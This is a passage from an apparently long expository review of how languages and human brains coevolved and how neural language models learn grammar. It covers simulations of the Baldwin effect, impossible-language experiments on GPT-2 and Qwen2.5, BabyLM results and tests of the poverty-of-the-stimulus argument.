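| 1 | 1 | Never learns it |

When the language stayed fixed, genes that matched it spread. With even modest rates of change, neutral genes spread instead. The table shows why: a bias saves at most one attempt when it is right but costs many when it is wrong. If p is the strength of the bias and q is the share of the time that the language has the favoured value, a biased learner needs on average

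q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p)

attempts. This equals the neutral learner's 2 when q = p. A bias of 0.95 therefore saves time in the long run only if the language agrees with it more than 95% of the time.

In *The Baldwin Effect Works for Functional, but Not Arbitrary, Features of Language*, Christiansen, Reali and Chater report a related series of simulations with 100 learners and 20 language features. Half the genes were neutral at the start, biased genes had a strength of 0.95, and the fastest half of the learners reproduced, with a mutation rate of 1%. When the language was fixed, more than 95% of the successful learners' genes matched it after 51 generations. This Baldwin effect also appeared in every other setting, after 23 to 1,045 generations. The researchers then made the language change at random at a rate of 10%, ten times the mutation rate. With this change, the effect appeared only if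 the learners' genes determined at least half of the direction of change, and it took 835 generations. If genes controlled that much of a language from the start, little would be left for later evolution to make inborn.

Features that helped learners communicate did become inborn in another simulation, where learners who communicated well had more offspring. This took 33 to 269 generations, even when every gene began as neutral. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that word learning, working memory and the vocal tract could have evolved this way. But the result is partly built into their simulation, because random errors disturb individual learners while the features that help most stay the same.

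Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity*, split a simulated population into two groups, each with its own language. When the languages changed slowly, each group's genes adapted to its own language, and the groups diverged genetically. When the languages changed quickly, both groups kept neutral genes and could have learned either language. Real people resemble the second case. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians separated from those of modern Europeans at least 40,000 years ago, yet children from both populations can learn any language.

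A defender of inborn grammar could reply that people adapted to an early, slow-changing language before they spread around the world. Baronchelli and colleagues tested this in a simulation by raising the rate of language change from zero to 10% over 2,000 generations. The simulated genes adapted to the early language but lost that adaptation as the language changed faster. Selection then favoured flexible learning, which is itself an adaptation to language.

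### How secure the result is

These results depend heavily on the large penalty for a wrong bias. In *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, de Boer and Thompson (2018) made the gains and losses equal and calculated the chance that the descendants of one biased learner would take over a population of neutral ones. In a population of 500 whose language changes about every ten generations, the chance is about a third of what it would be if the language didn't change. In a population of 15,000 whose language changes every two generations, it is an eighth to a tenth of what it would be without change. Fast language change therefore makes it much harder for a bias to spread, but a bias can sometimes spread anyway.

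Biased learners do better than chance even when their gains and losses are equal, because if a few of them become established by luck, the language spends more time in the state they prefer, and their bias then brings more gains than losses. Luck matters most in small populations, and early human populations were small. De Boer and Thompson cite an estimated effective size of 12,800, with drops to as few as 600. However, their model leaves out sexual recombination and new mutations, and assumes that the whole population shares one language at a time.

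Azumagakito, Suzuki and Arita (2018), in *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, question whether languages change so much faster than genes. Evolution of any kind looks faster over short intervals, and researchers usually measure culture over shorter intervals than biology. In their simulation of 2,000 individuals over 10,000 generations, languages fluctuated quickly, but biological evolution kept pace over the long term. But the property that evolved was expressiveness, which is useful in every generation. The result therefore supports adaptation to useful features of language and does little to weaken the argument about arbitrary ones.

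### Why inborn biases may stay weak

Even if genes can keep up with a language, selection for a strong bias may be weak. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016), in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition*, modelled this with Bayesian learners who inherit their priors. The simplest version has two languages. Each learner has many genes, such as 100, and the share that favours language 1 is that learner's prior for it. An even mixture gives a prior of 0.5, and if all the genes favour one language, the learner cannot learn the other. Learners receive slightly noisy data from the previous generation and choose the most probable language. Those who share a language with more of their peers have more offspring, and genes occasionally mutate.

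Kirby describes two runs of the model, one beginning with learners who had no preference and the other with learners who could acquire only language 1. In both, the first generation heard language 1 only slightly more often than the other language. By the end of both runs, almost everyone spoke language 1 but had only a very weak inborn bias towards it. When the researchers turned culture off, so that people's languages depended only on their priors, strong constraints did evolve.

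A calculation shows why culture has this effect. Suppose a learner hears two utterances from a speaker of language 1, and each points to the right language 95% of the time. If both point to the same language, the learner chooses it unless the prior is extreme. In 9.5% of cases they conflict and cancel out, so the choice depends on the prior. A learner with a prior of 0.49 for language 1 then chooses wrongly, and so learns language 1 with an overall probability of 0.9025. A learner with a prior of 0.51 chooses correctly in those cases, which raises the probability to 0.9975, a difference large enough for selection to act on. A prior of 0.94 also gives 0.9975, so selection doesn't favour it over 0.51, and mutations tend to move the genes back towards an even mixture.

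Researchers say that culture "unmasks" small biases by giving them large effects, and "masks" the strength of a bias by making it irrelevant. But in this example masking depends on learners being maximisers, who always choose the most probable language. If they are samplers, priors of 0.51 and 0.94 give success rates of about 0.949 and 0.992, so learners with the stronger bias still do better. Kirby reports that the main result held under a wide range of assumptions. Smith also notes that in the moving-target models, fitness depends on how quickly or accurately people learn, so selection can always act on the strength of a bias. If children benefit from learning to speak a year earlier, a strong bias may be an advantage even though everyone learns the language eventually.

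Thompson and colleagues conclude that the strong nativist view of language is false. Kirby makes the narrower claim that selection for communication is unlikely to have produced strong constraints specific to language, so any strong constraints are probably general. His claim is safer because Chomsky and his colleagues do not think Merge evolved for communication.

### Genes, vocal learning and the language network

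Biological evidence helps show which of these possible changes happened. The best-known gene linked to speech is FOXP2. In 2001 researchers found that a change to one DNA letter in this gene caused a speech disorder in half the members of a three-generation family. Arnon and colleagues explain that the disorder mainly affects how people sequence mouth and face movements, although affected family members also have trouble producing and understanding language. Other vertebrates, including fish and birds, have versions of the gene. Mice with the family's mutation have trouble learning movements, and young zebra finches learn their songs less well when researchers reduce the gene's activity in one part of the brain.

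FOXP2 therefore seems to contribute to an old system for learning movements, which people use for speech and zebra finches for song. The human protein acquired two changes after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but before they split from those of Neanderthals about 600,000 years ago. These changes are too old to explain a sudden origin of language in the last 100,000 years. One study of mice given the human changes found no effect on the calls of adult males, while a later one found more complex calls in social settings. Nobody has shown that language caused the changes to spread.

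Vocal learning is a better candidate for an adaptation to speech. Other primates have little ability to learn new sounds, but some birds, bats, whales, seals and elephants can do it. People probably gained most of this ability after their lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Infants also babble without outside reward, and people have a strong drive to share information, which is rare in other animals. These traits help with any language, so they stay useful when words and grammar change.

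Smith describes a simulation by Bart de Boer in which such an ability keeps growing. Vowels spread out until they fill the range of sounds that speakers can make and tell apart. Speakers with a slightly larger range or finer hearing then communicate better and have more offspring, and the vowels spread out further. *Modeling Coevolution between Language and Memory Capacity during Language Origin* likewise reports simulations in which language and memory develop together.

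The brain also has a network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds strongly to language. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have found that it responds to both spoken and written words and sentences, but little to arithmetic, music or logic puzzles. Some people with severe damage to these areas can barely use sentences but can still do sums and reason about other people's thoughts. This specialisation does not by itself show that the network evolved for language, because the brain can also develop specialised areas through learning, most clearly for reading.

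### Writing as a special case

The earliest writing, a system of accounting marks, appeared around 3300 BCE. Children in every society learn to talk or sign without lessons, but someone has to teach them to read. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) considers writing far too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for it.

At 25 years a generation, people have been writing for about 210 generations. The simulated learners adapted to a fixed language in 51, and some human populations adapted to drinking milk within roughly the last 10,000 years, so the age of writing alone doesn't settle whether human brains adapted to it. But selection for reading has never been anything like as strong as selection in the simulation, where the slower half of the learners had no offspring. Until the last two centuries most people couldn't read, and those who could used very different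 scripts.

Skilled readers have a patch of visual cortex, called the visual word form area, that responds selectively to strings of letters. It becomes selective only after a person learns to read. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen call this neuronal recycling, because reading takes over tissue that evolved for other purposes. Reading and writing also come to rely on partly different brain areas. Damage in one place can leave people able to write but unable to read, while damage elsewhere can leave them able to read but unable to write. A brain area can therefore be specialised for a skill without having evolved for it. The same could be true of parts of the language network, although speech is old enough for evolution to have contributed too.

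Human brains are very unlikely to have adapted to text in particular. People and language models both have to learn writing, although people start with a visual system and usually a spoken language. But writing records languages that people had already shaped through speech, so text still has patterns that suit human learners.

### What a model does not inherit

Languages adapted to human brains more than the reverse. Languages can change to suit their learners within a few generations, whereas the most plausible changes in brains took far longer and mostly helped with language in general. Several of those brain changes, such as control of the voice, would not help a system that learns only from text.

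A model may also lack weak inborn biases about grammar, but a little data would make up for each one. In the earlier example of a regular and an irregular language, the outsider needed about nine more observations than a person. If the person's odds are only 51 to 49 and the outsider's are 49 to 51, the outsider needs, on average, less than half an extra observation. Even the lack of thousands of such biases would explain little of the roughly million-fold difference in data between a child and a model.

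Most of what a model lacks is therefore probably not specific to language. It includes human perception, memory limits and the motivation to communicate, all of which have shaped languages. Merge would be an important exception if Chomsky and his colleagues are right that people inherit this entire operation for building sentences. A network would then have to acquire something equivalent during training.

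## Which languages neural networks find easy to learn

To test how closely a network's guesses about language match those of human learners, researchers can train it on impossible languages, which no human community could have, and see whether it learns them as easily as real ones. Noam Chomsky and the linguist Andrea Moro have claimed that networks learn both equally easily, and concluded that people can learn nothing about human language from language models.

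The only experiment they cited was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. It used recurrent networks, which process text word by word and carry forward a summary of what came before. Networks trained on reversed sentences or randomised vocabularies still became very accurate at matching verbs to subjects. But final accuracy doesn't show how easily a network learned, so later studies have compared the whole course of learning.

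### The impossible-language test

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take a large collection of real sentences.
2. Alter every sentence by the same rule, such as reversing its words.
3. Train networks of the same design on the original and on each altered version, starting from random weights.
4. At intervals during training, measure how well each network predicts new sentences from its own version.

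The measurements form a learning curve, which usually plots perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average penalty in bits, so lower is better. An average penalty of 4 bits per token gives a perplexity of 16, the same uncertainty as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Mission*, using the smallest version of GPT-2 and a collection of English meant to resemble what a child hears. They trained five networks on each version of the collection and tested them on 10,000 sentences. The table applies their alterations to an invented sentence, "the cook tastes the cold soup with a spoon", and treats each word as one token.

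| Alteration | Result | Perplexity compared with the English control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New random order for every sentence | no fixed result | Highest |
| Same scrambled order for all sentences of one length | soup cook spoon the a the tastes with cold | Much higher |
| Scrambling within groups of three | tastes the cook soup the cold spoon with a | Somewhat higher |
| Even-numbered positions first, counting from zero | the tastes cold with spoon cook the soup a | Somewhat higher |
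| Full reversal | spoon a with soup cold the tastes cook the | Slightly higher |
| Verb ending (#) placed four words late | the cook taste the cold soup with # a spoon | Very slightly higher |

GPT-2 did best on the control in every group, but a gap is not always due to how the network learns. Each English sentence has exactly one reversed form and one form under a fixed scramble, so an ideal predictor would have the same total penalty on all three. If a network does worse on the reversed or fixed-scramble text, the cause is how it learns. Random scrambling makes the text itself less predictable for any learner. Nine different words have 362,880 possible orders, so random scrambling can add up to 18.5 bits to a nine-word sentence, or about 2 bits a word.

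Kallini and colleagues think the remaining differences reflect information locality, the tendency for words that help to predict each other to appear close together. In the invented sentence, "cold" and "soup" are neighbours. Reversing the sentence keeps them together, but putting the even-numbered words first moves them five positions apart. A network that learns short-range patterns most easily should therefore have very little trouble with the reversed version but struggle with the even-first version, as GPT-2 did.

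Perplexity may barely rise when a difficulty affects only a few words. If one token in 20 is a verb ending, and misplacing the endings makes each one 2 bits harder to predict, the average rises by only 0.1 bit and perplexity by about 7%. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured how well GPT-2 predicted the endings alone. Throughout training, it predicted them best when they directly followed the verb. Placing the ending four tokens after the verb was easier for GPT-2 than placing it four words after, since tokens are the units it receives.

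GPT-2 did learn the counting rules, and the researchers looked at how. They ran a network on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal activity with activity from the plural version, and checked whether it now favoured a plural ending. They repeated this at different layers and positions to trace where the network kept the subject's number. In all three kinds of network, this information stayed at the subject's position for about three layers and then moved to the position just before the ending. The network with natural endings had nearly perfected this mechanism after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others.

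### Nine languages and a different answer

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Imry Ziv, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla extended the test to nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They took 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each language, altered the text in six ways and trained GPT-2 on every version.

The real language had the better learning curve in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance alone would give 27. It did better in eight of nine cases when the altered version swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when the altered version was fully reversed and two of nine when the first and third words changed places. Across the other three alterations, it did better in 16 of 27 cases.

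This count gives a tiny gap the same weight as a large one, and most pairs of curves nearly coincided. The study also seems to have trained only one network per version, since the researchers report about 81 hours of computing, at roughly an hour each, for 81 versions including controls. Another random start could have reversed some of the closest results. But that doesn't explain why scrambling whole sentences, which greatly hindered GPT-2 in the earlier study, had so little effect here.

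Tokenisation may be part of the reason. GPT-2's usual tokeniser splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and the last piece is very easy to predict after the first two. Kallini and colleagues scrambled tokens, which separated such pieces and removed many easy predictions. Ziv, Lan and Chemla used whole words as tokens, so their scrambles left words intact. Some of the scrambled languages' disadvantage in Kallini and colleagues' study may therefore have come from broken words rather than unnatural syntax.

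The two studies also used different kinds of text and slightly different training settings. Ziv, Lan and Chemla concede that such choices could have changed the result, but argue that a sound measure of ease of learning should not be so sensitive to them. That is a reasonable criticism of the method, but it applies equally to their own result. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) adds to the doubt because it reports a far larger gap than either of the other studies. GPT-2's final loss was 0.83 on natural English and 1.81 on reversed English, also from a single run of each.

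A stricter test is whether every real language is easier than every impossible one. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that models do not separate the two sets this way. Ziv, Lan and Chemla likewise found that Russian and Italian were harder for GPT-2 than all the altered versions of the other languages. However, perplexity is a poor way to compare languages. Suppose two languages express a message that carries 40 bits, one in ten words and the other in five longer ones. The first has 4 bits per word and a perplexity of 16, and the second has 8 bits per word and a perplexity of 256. The second language looks 16 times as hard, even though the messages are equally predictable. Comparing a language with altered versions of itself avoids this problem.

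### Larger models

These studies used a small model from 2019. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested larger ones, including several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered version than on its control, with model sizes in billions of weights.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1) | Qwen2.5 (0.5) | Qwen2.5 (7) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
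| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scramble | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Fixed scramble | 58.3% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered positions first | 30.3% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Reversal from a random point | 9.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, so they can master an impossible language as long as its rule preserves the meaning. But the Qwen models had trained on about 18 trillion tokens before the experiment began. For a model that knows English, reversed English is closer to an encoding of a familiar language than to a new one. Most of the narrowing also occurs between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, which had trained on very different amounts of text. Among the Qwen models, which had all trained on the same amount, the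 gap for fixed scrambles hardly changed between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. The experiment therefore shows that already trained models can adapt to strange versions of English, but it can't show what a large network would find easy to learn from scratch.

### The dispute over useful biases

The linguists Futrell and Mahowald take the results from GPT-2 as evidence that language models have inductive biases that suit human language. They trace the bias towards information locality to next-token prediction. Human languages show the same tendency, as in "big brown box", where the adjective that better predicts "box" stands next to it.

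They also suggest a bias against highly sensitive rules, in which a small change to the input changes the output. Whether a string contains an odd number of a's is an extreme case, since adding or removing one flips the answer. A transformer can represent such a rule, but only with finely balanced weights that training is unlikely to find. Human languages have few rules like this. One exception is repeated negation, as in "The soup is not not not not cold", which most people would have to count through to understand.

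Neither bias is an absolute limit on what a network can learn, and both can depend on training as well as design. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald describe recurrent networks that learned a rule based on word order when trained to turn English statements into questions. Models given the same data but a more realistic training task learned the rule based on sentence structure instead.

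In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Johan Bolhuis, Moro and two colleagues reject the claim of useful biases. They point out that the models in the GPT-2 study did worst on randomly scrambled text, which has no structure and so is not a language. The calculation about word orders supports this point. They argue that the other gaps were small or absent and could reflect how complex the altered rules were to compute. They add that networks readily learn rules based on linear order but children cannot. Bowers and Mitchell go further in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, arguing that a model that learns even some impossible languages cannot be an account of how people learn.

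Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version in the GPT-2 study was harder than English, and that a bias can help with language without being specific to it. They also question whether people would pass the same test. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Bolhuis and his co-authors cite the same study because a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region important for grammar, responded differently to the impossible rules. Both findings can hold, since people may learn a counting rule the way they would solve a puzzle. But the volunteers' learning curves would not have distinguished the possible rules from the impossible ones.

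Other human evidence is less favourable to Futrell and Mahowald. Chemla and Nefdt describe a 1993 experiment in which Christopher, a man with an exceptional talent for languages, was taught an invented language called Epun. Neither he nor the control group learned its rules that ignored sentence structure. However, Christopher also had trouble with some rules that did depend on structure but were supposed to be impossible.

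The two sides are partly answering different questions. If GPT-2 learns reversed English almost as well as English, it is clearly not a good model of a child. But when a network is learning a real language, it matters little how easily it could have learned another. It matters more that words which predict each other are usually close together in human languages, and that networks learn such patterns early.

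### A word order missing from the data

English speakers say "these two dogs" and "two fluffy dogs", not "two these dogs" or "fluffy two dogs". The adjective, which describes the dogs themselves, goes nearest the noun. The number comes next, and words such as "these", which pick out a particular group, go furthest away. In a sample of 576 languages, about 82% follow an order that fits these layers of meaning, although in many the modifiers come after the noun. People who learn an artificial language one modifier at a time usually choose such an order when they first have to combine two modifiers.

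Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave networks a similar task. In about six million sentences from English Wikipedia, they found 148,367 with nouns that had several such modifiers. They replaced each with versions in which the noun had only one, so that "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". They then trained five networks of each of three sizes on the resulting text and compared the probabilities that the networks assigned to the usual and swapped orders in 150 test phrases.

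The smallest networks gave the usual order the higher probability in 76% of cases, the middle size in 73% and the largest in 70%. The preference was strongest for pairs such as "these two", at 94% in the two smaller sizes, and weakest for pairs such as "these fluffy". The networks match people only partly, because people typically show their strongest preference for pairs such as "these fluffy".

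Adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns than numbers are, so one possible explanation is that learners put the modifier most closely associated with a noun next to it. But this association predicted the networks' choices in only 52% to 54% of test phrases, barely better than guessing. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld suspect that the networks had learned something more abstract.

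The text may also have contained indirect evidence. The researchers did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases like "the two dogs" remained. A network that learned to treat "these" like "the" could have inferred that "these" goes before a number. This would explain the strong result for "these two", but we would then expect an equally strong result for "these fluffy", since phrases like "the fluffy dog" remained too.

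The networks had trained on English, so their preference did not come from their design alone. Earlier speakers' preferences had produced patterns in the rest of the language that fit the missing phrases, and the networks could extend those patterns without sharing the speakers' preferences.

### Regular languages

Regularity helps networks for a similar reason. In *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2024), Galke, Ram and Raviv used ten small languages that groups of people had invented in an earlier experiment. Each had 23 labels for scenes in which one of four shapes moved in some direction. They scored each language by how closely differences between labels tracked differences between scenes, and the scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.85. In a low-scoring language, two similar scenes might be called "kuim" and "goom", while in a high-scoring one they might be called "fest-ii" and "fest-ui".

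They compared 100 people, 1,000 small recurrent networks that started from random weights, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which received the 23 labels in its prompt. All three kinds of learner generalised better from the more structured languages and agreed more in the labels they invented. For a new scene in one fairly structured language, a person and GPT-3.5 both produced "muif-i" and a network produced "muif-a". In one of the least structured languages, the answers for a new scene were "kokoke", "tik-tik" and "seefe".

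The networks remembered labels better than people did, so poor memory does not explain why structure helps them. People failed to reproduce 33% of the labels exactly, compared with 14% for the recurrent networks and 7% for GPT-3.5. As the recurrent networks trained longer, structure mattered less for remembering old labels but more for inventing new ones. Galke and colleagues suggest that regular languages help because their parts recur. With four shapes and 23 scenes, a part that stands for one shape appears in about six labels, whereas a label that shares no parts with the others appears only once.

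They also re-analysed another team's tests of how well language models inflect made-up words in many real languages. The more irregular a language was, the worse the models did, with a correlation of −0.96 between the two rankings. The results don't show that networks share human preferences about which regularities to expect, because a learner could show this pattern without having those preferences. None of the ten invented languages was impossible, and a language can be unnatural but perfectly regular, as reversed English is.

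### Two rounds of optimisation

Chemla and Nefdt think results like these are hard to interpret even when a network resembles people. They first question the idea of a "vanilla" learner, a standard network that could serve as a neutral baseline. If such a network learned English as a child does, human learning would seem to need no special biases for language, but today's networks are not a random sample of possible learners.

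Chemla and Nefdt describe two rounds of optimisation. The first is ordinary training. In the second, researchers and companies compare different networks, keep those that do well, and modify them further. They estimate that thousands of laboratories have tested millions of language models over a few decades. The second round resembles natural selection, although people choose the goals and many of the changes.

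Tests of language ability play a part in the second round. A test usually starts as a challenge that existing models fail. Developers then prefer designs that pass it, and companies may tune a model on similar tasks before releasing it. When later models pass, their success looks like a by-product of learning to predict text, but the test helped determine which models developers kept. Some models pass tests of how English forms questions with words such as "who" and "what" but fail on related constructions. Chemla and Nefdt expect developers to target those failures next.

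A model's success at learning a language is weak evidence against inborn biases in people, because developers chose the model's own biases for a similar task. This argument has also been applied to the GPT-2 study, in which a model designed for human languages unsurprisingly learned English more easily than scrambled English. The same problem affects comparisons with child development. If a model masters simple sentences before questions, as children do, the order may come from the data or from the biases that developers selected.

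A fair test would sample learners at random from those with no special bias for language and train them on the kind of input children get. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network came closer than most, although they chose its settings with natural text in mind.

Chemla and Nefdt also argue that a model trained on English learns more than English. Researchers can search for strings of tokens that make a model complete a sentence correctly, for example by naming a country's capital. Some of the best strings for this are nonsense to people but work better than "The capital city of France is". Chemla and Nefdt describe such strings as a secret, impossible language that models learn as a side effect. "Language" may be too strong a word for strings chosen only because they work, but they show that models respond to more than English text.

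van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*, apply the comparison with evolution to training itself. They argue that a model does not learn language as a child does but evolves very rapidly in an environment of pure text. The analogy has some force, since training starts from random weights and has to produce whatever a child inherits as well as what a child learns. But the mechanism is different. Natural selection works on variation among many organisms, whereas training calculates how to improve a single network and adjusts it directly. Chemla and Nefdt's second round, in which people choose among competing models, is closer to selection.

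### How strong the selection could be

Developers selected models that fit English, so the claim that a model shares neither of the two histories with human languages is partly false. How much this matters depends on how much such selection could improve the fit.

Picking the best of a million random network designs supplies at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, of information about what suits language. Repeated selection can supply more. If developers spread a million tests over 100 rounds, and each time kept the best of 10,000 variations on the last winner, the total would be at most 100 × 13.3, or about 1,330 bits. That is enough to store roughly 166 characters of plain text, far too little for a grammar of English. Some of that information would also reflect other goals, such as speed and cost.

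However, developers choose designs deliberately and can build ideas directly into them, and this calculation does not limit how much they can build in. The transformer itself came from work on machine translation. But Futrell and Mahowald report that machine learning has moved away from designs tailored to one subject and towards flexible ones that learn quickly from data. Researchers who built sentence structure into networks made learning somewhat more efficient, but the networks still learned far less efficiently than children. Since the designs that developers kept also work well on images and sound, much of what they selected must be useful beyond language.

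The impossible-language results also suggest that selection has not given networks detailed human preferences. If it had, GPT-2 should have had much more difficulty learning reversed English and counting rules than English, but the gaps were small or inconsistent. Chemla worked on both the nine-language study and the argument about selection. The two are compatible only if selection produced models that do well on human languages without making them learn as people do. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and networks have been through years of further selection since then.

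Researchers could also deliberately select network designs with human-like learning preferences. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes refining designs until they separate possible from impossible languages more clearly, for example by limiting the mechanisms that let a network use distant words. A model built this way would no longer be independent evidence that such preferences arise naturally, but it could show which changes are enough to produce them.

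So far, developers have mostly chosen designs by how well the models perform after training on as much text as they can provide. This favours designs that keep improving with more data, even if they learn little from a small sample. Languages, by contrast, have been passed down through children, who learn from much less data.

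## How much text a learner without a human brain needs

Saldaña Ulloa estimates that a child is exposed to ten million to a hundred million words by adolescence. The Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per English token, that is about 13.5 trillion words, or 135,000 to 1.35 million times as many as the child gets.

These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The ratio of tokens to words varies because tokenisers split some words but not others, and treat other languages and computer code differently. Counts also depend on how repetition is treated. As *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out, someone who reads a thousand-word article ten times has used one article but read ten thousand words. Estimates for children include every repeated word they hear, whereas the size of a corpus doesn't include repeated training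 passes over the same text.

A bigger problem is that the child and the model are learning different things. Qwen2.5's training text covered chemistry, programming and many languages besides English. To find out how much text it takes to learn a language, researchers have to train networks on corpora about the size of a child's language input and test them on grammar.

### What positive examples can teach

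Text consists almost entirely of things people do say, and nothing in it marks what they never would. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, trace concern about this to E. Mark Gold. In 1967 Gold proved that a learner given an endless stream of grammatical sentences, but no examples labelled ungrammatical, is not in general guaranteed to ever settle on the right grammar.

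To see why, suppose one language allows only "very cold", the next also allows "very very cold", and so on, while a final language allows any number of "very"s. A speaker repeats "very cold" until the learner settles on the first language, then adds "very very cold" until the learner settles on the second, and continues in this way. A learner that can master every limited language will keep changing its guess forever, so it never settles on the unlimited language, even though it eventually hears every sentence of that language. Guessing the unlimited language early doesn't help, because if the guess is wrong, no sentence will ever contradict it.

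In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which sets of languages can be learned from example sentences alone. Each language must have a finite "telltale" group of sentences that no smaller language in the set fully contains. The unlimited language has no telltale, because every finite list of its sentences also fits one of the limited languages. Cheng and Cotterell note that the expressive grammars linguists have proposed for human languages also fail Angluin's condition.

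A learner that uses probabilities can treat the absence of a construction as evidence against it. Suppose a permissive grammar would produce a certain construction once in 1,000 sentences on average, and a strict grammar never would. After 10,000 sentences without it, the evidence favours the strict grammar by about 22,000 to 1. The learner also only has to get the language's probabilities nearly right, rather than identify the language exactly. This reasoning assumes that the sentences are a fair sample, whereas Gold let an adversary choose their order.

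The problem is then how much text the learner needs. If the permissive grammar would produce the construction only once in ten million sentences, the learner needs 100 million sentences to reach the same odds, far more than a child hears. Gold's and Angluin's theorems apply to both children and networks, so they can't explain why networks need more data than children. Rare constructions could explain the difference if children start with better guesses about them than networks do.

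### Grammar from child-sized corpora

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to build the best language model from at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard 100-million-word corpus for 2025 contained 29 million words of conversation with children, along with children's books, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and recorded dialogue. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers also limited the total text a model could process, counting repeats, to ten times the corpus size. They did so because models had improved the previous year with more passes through the text, and no child hears the same hundred million words dozens of times.

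The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as the grammatical "Only Bill would ever complain" and the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts individual human performance at close to 90%. The best model in the review was GPT-BERT, which learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% after 100 million.

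Progress since then has been modest. GPT-BERT won in 2024, and in 2025 no new entry in the 100-million-word category beat its average score on the language tasks. The 2026 challenge added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best scores posted for each language by 6 May, on separate tests of the same kind: 80.75% for English, from the 100-million-word category, and 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, each with 50 million words.

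Charpentier and colleagues also found that some BabyLM models did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights, which had trained on trillions of tokens. So most of those tokens were not needed for this sort of grammar. Other abilities need more text. On a test of everyday knowledge, the BabyLM models scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. They also couldn't learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the mechanisms behind this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

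### Rules that children rarely hear demonstrated

BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, but Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus concerns rules for which children hear almost no decisive examples. For instance, to learn that English speakers form questions by moving the "is" of the main clause to the front, a child would need to hear questions like "Is the soup that is on the stove cold?" According to the argument, if such sentences are too rare to teach the rule, children must be born with something that favours it.

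Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four such rules. They cite estimates that a child hears between 6 and 60 million words by age five, and they built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of it transcribed speech. Only 0.22% of the sentences directly demonstrated the question rule, and 0.07% the rule for words like "himself". They removed all such sentences, trained three GPT-2-type transformers on each corpus, and tested them on 500 sentence pairs for each of nine constructions. They also trained models on an unfiltered corpus of 100 million words and tested the original GPT-2, which had learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 7 billion words.

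| Rule | Example of what it excludes | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | Original GPT-2 | Children in earlier studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forming questions | Is the soup that on the stove is cold? | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% | 80% at about five |
| Limits on moving question words | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% | 78% at four for this type |
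| "Himself" and "herself" | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% | 89% at six |
| "Wanna" | Who do you wanna laugh? | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% | Adult-like by about four |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that even the models trained on 10 million words did better on all four rules than the 50% that guessing would give, without seeing any direct examples, and that putting the examples back made no consistent difference. They take this as evidence against the claim that such learning requires innate syntax.

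The results of their simplest model weaken that conclusion. It predicts each word from the four before it, so it can't follow the structure of a long sentence. Yet with 10 million words it did about as well as the transformers on "wanna", scoring 77%, and better than them on questions, scoring 61%. A model can evidently get scores like these from familiar strings of words. The transformers' results on "himself" and on moving question words are better evidence, although 53% is barely above chance.

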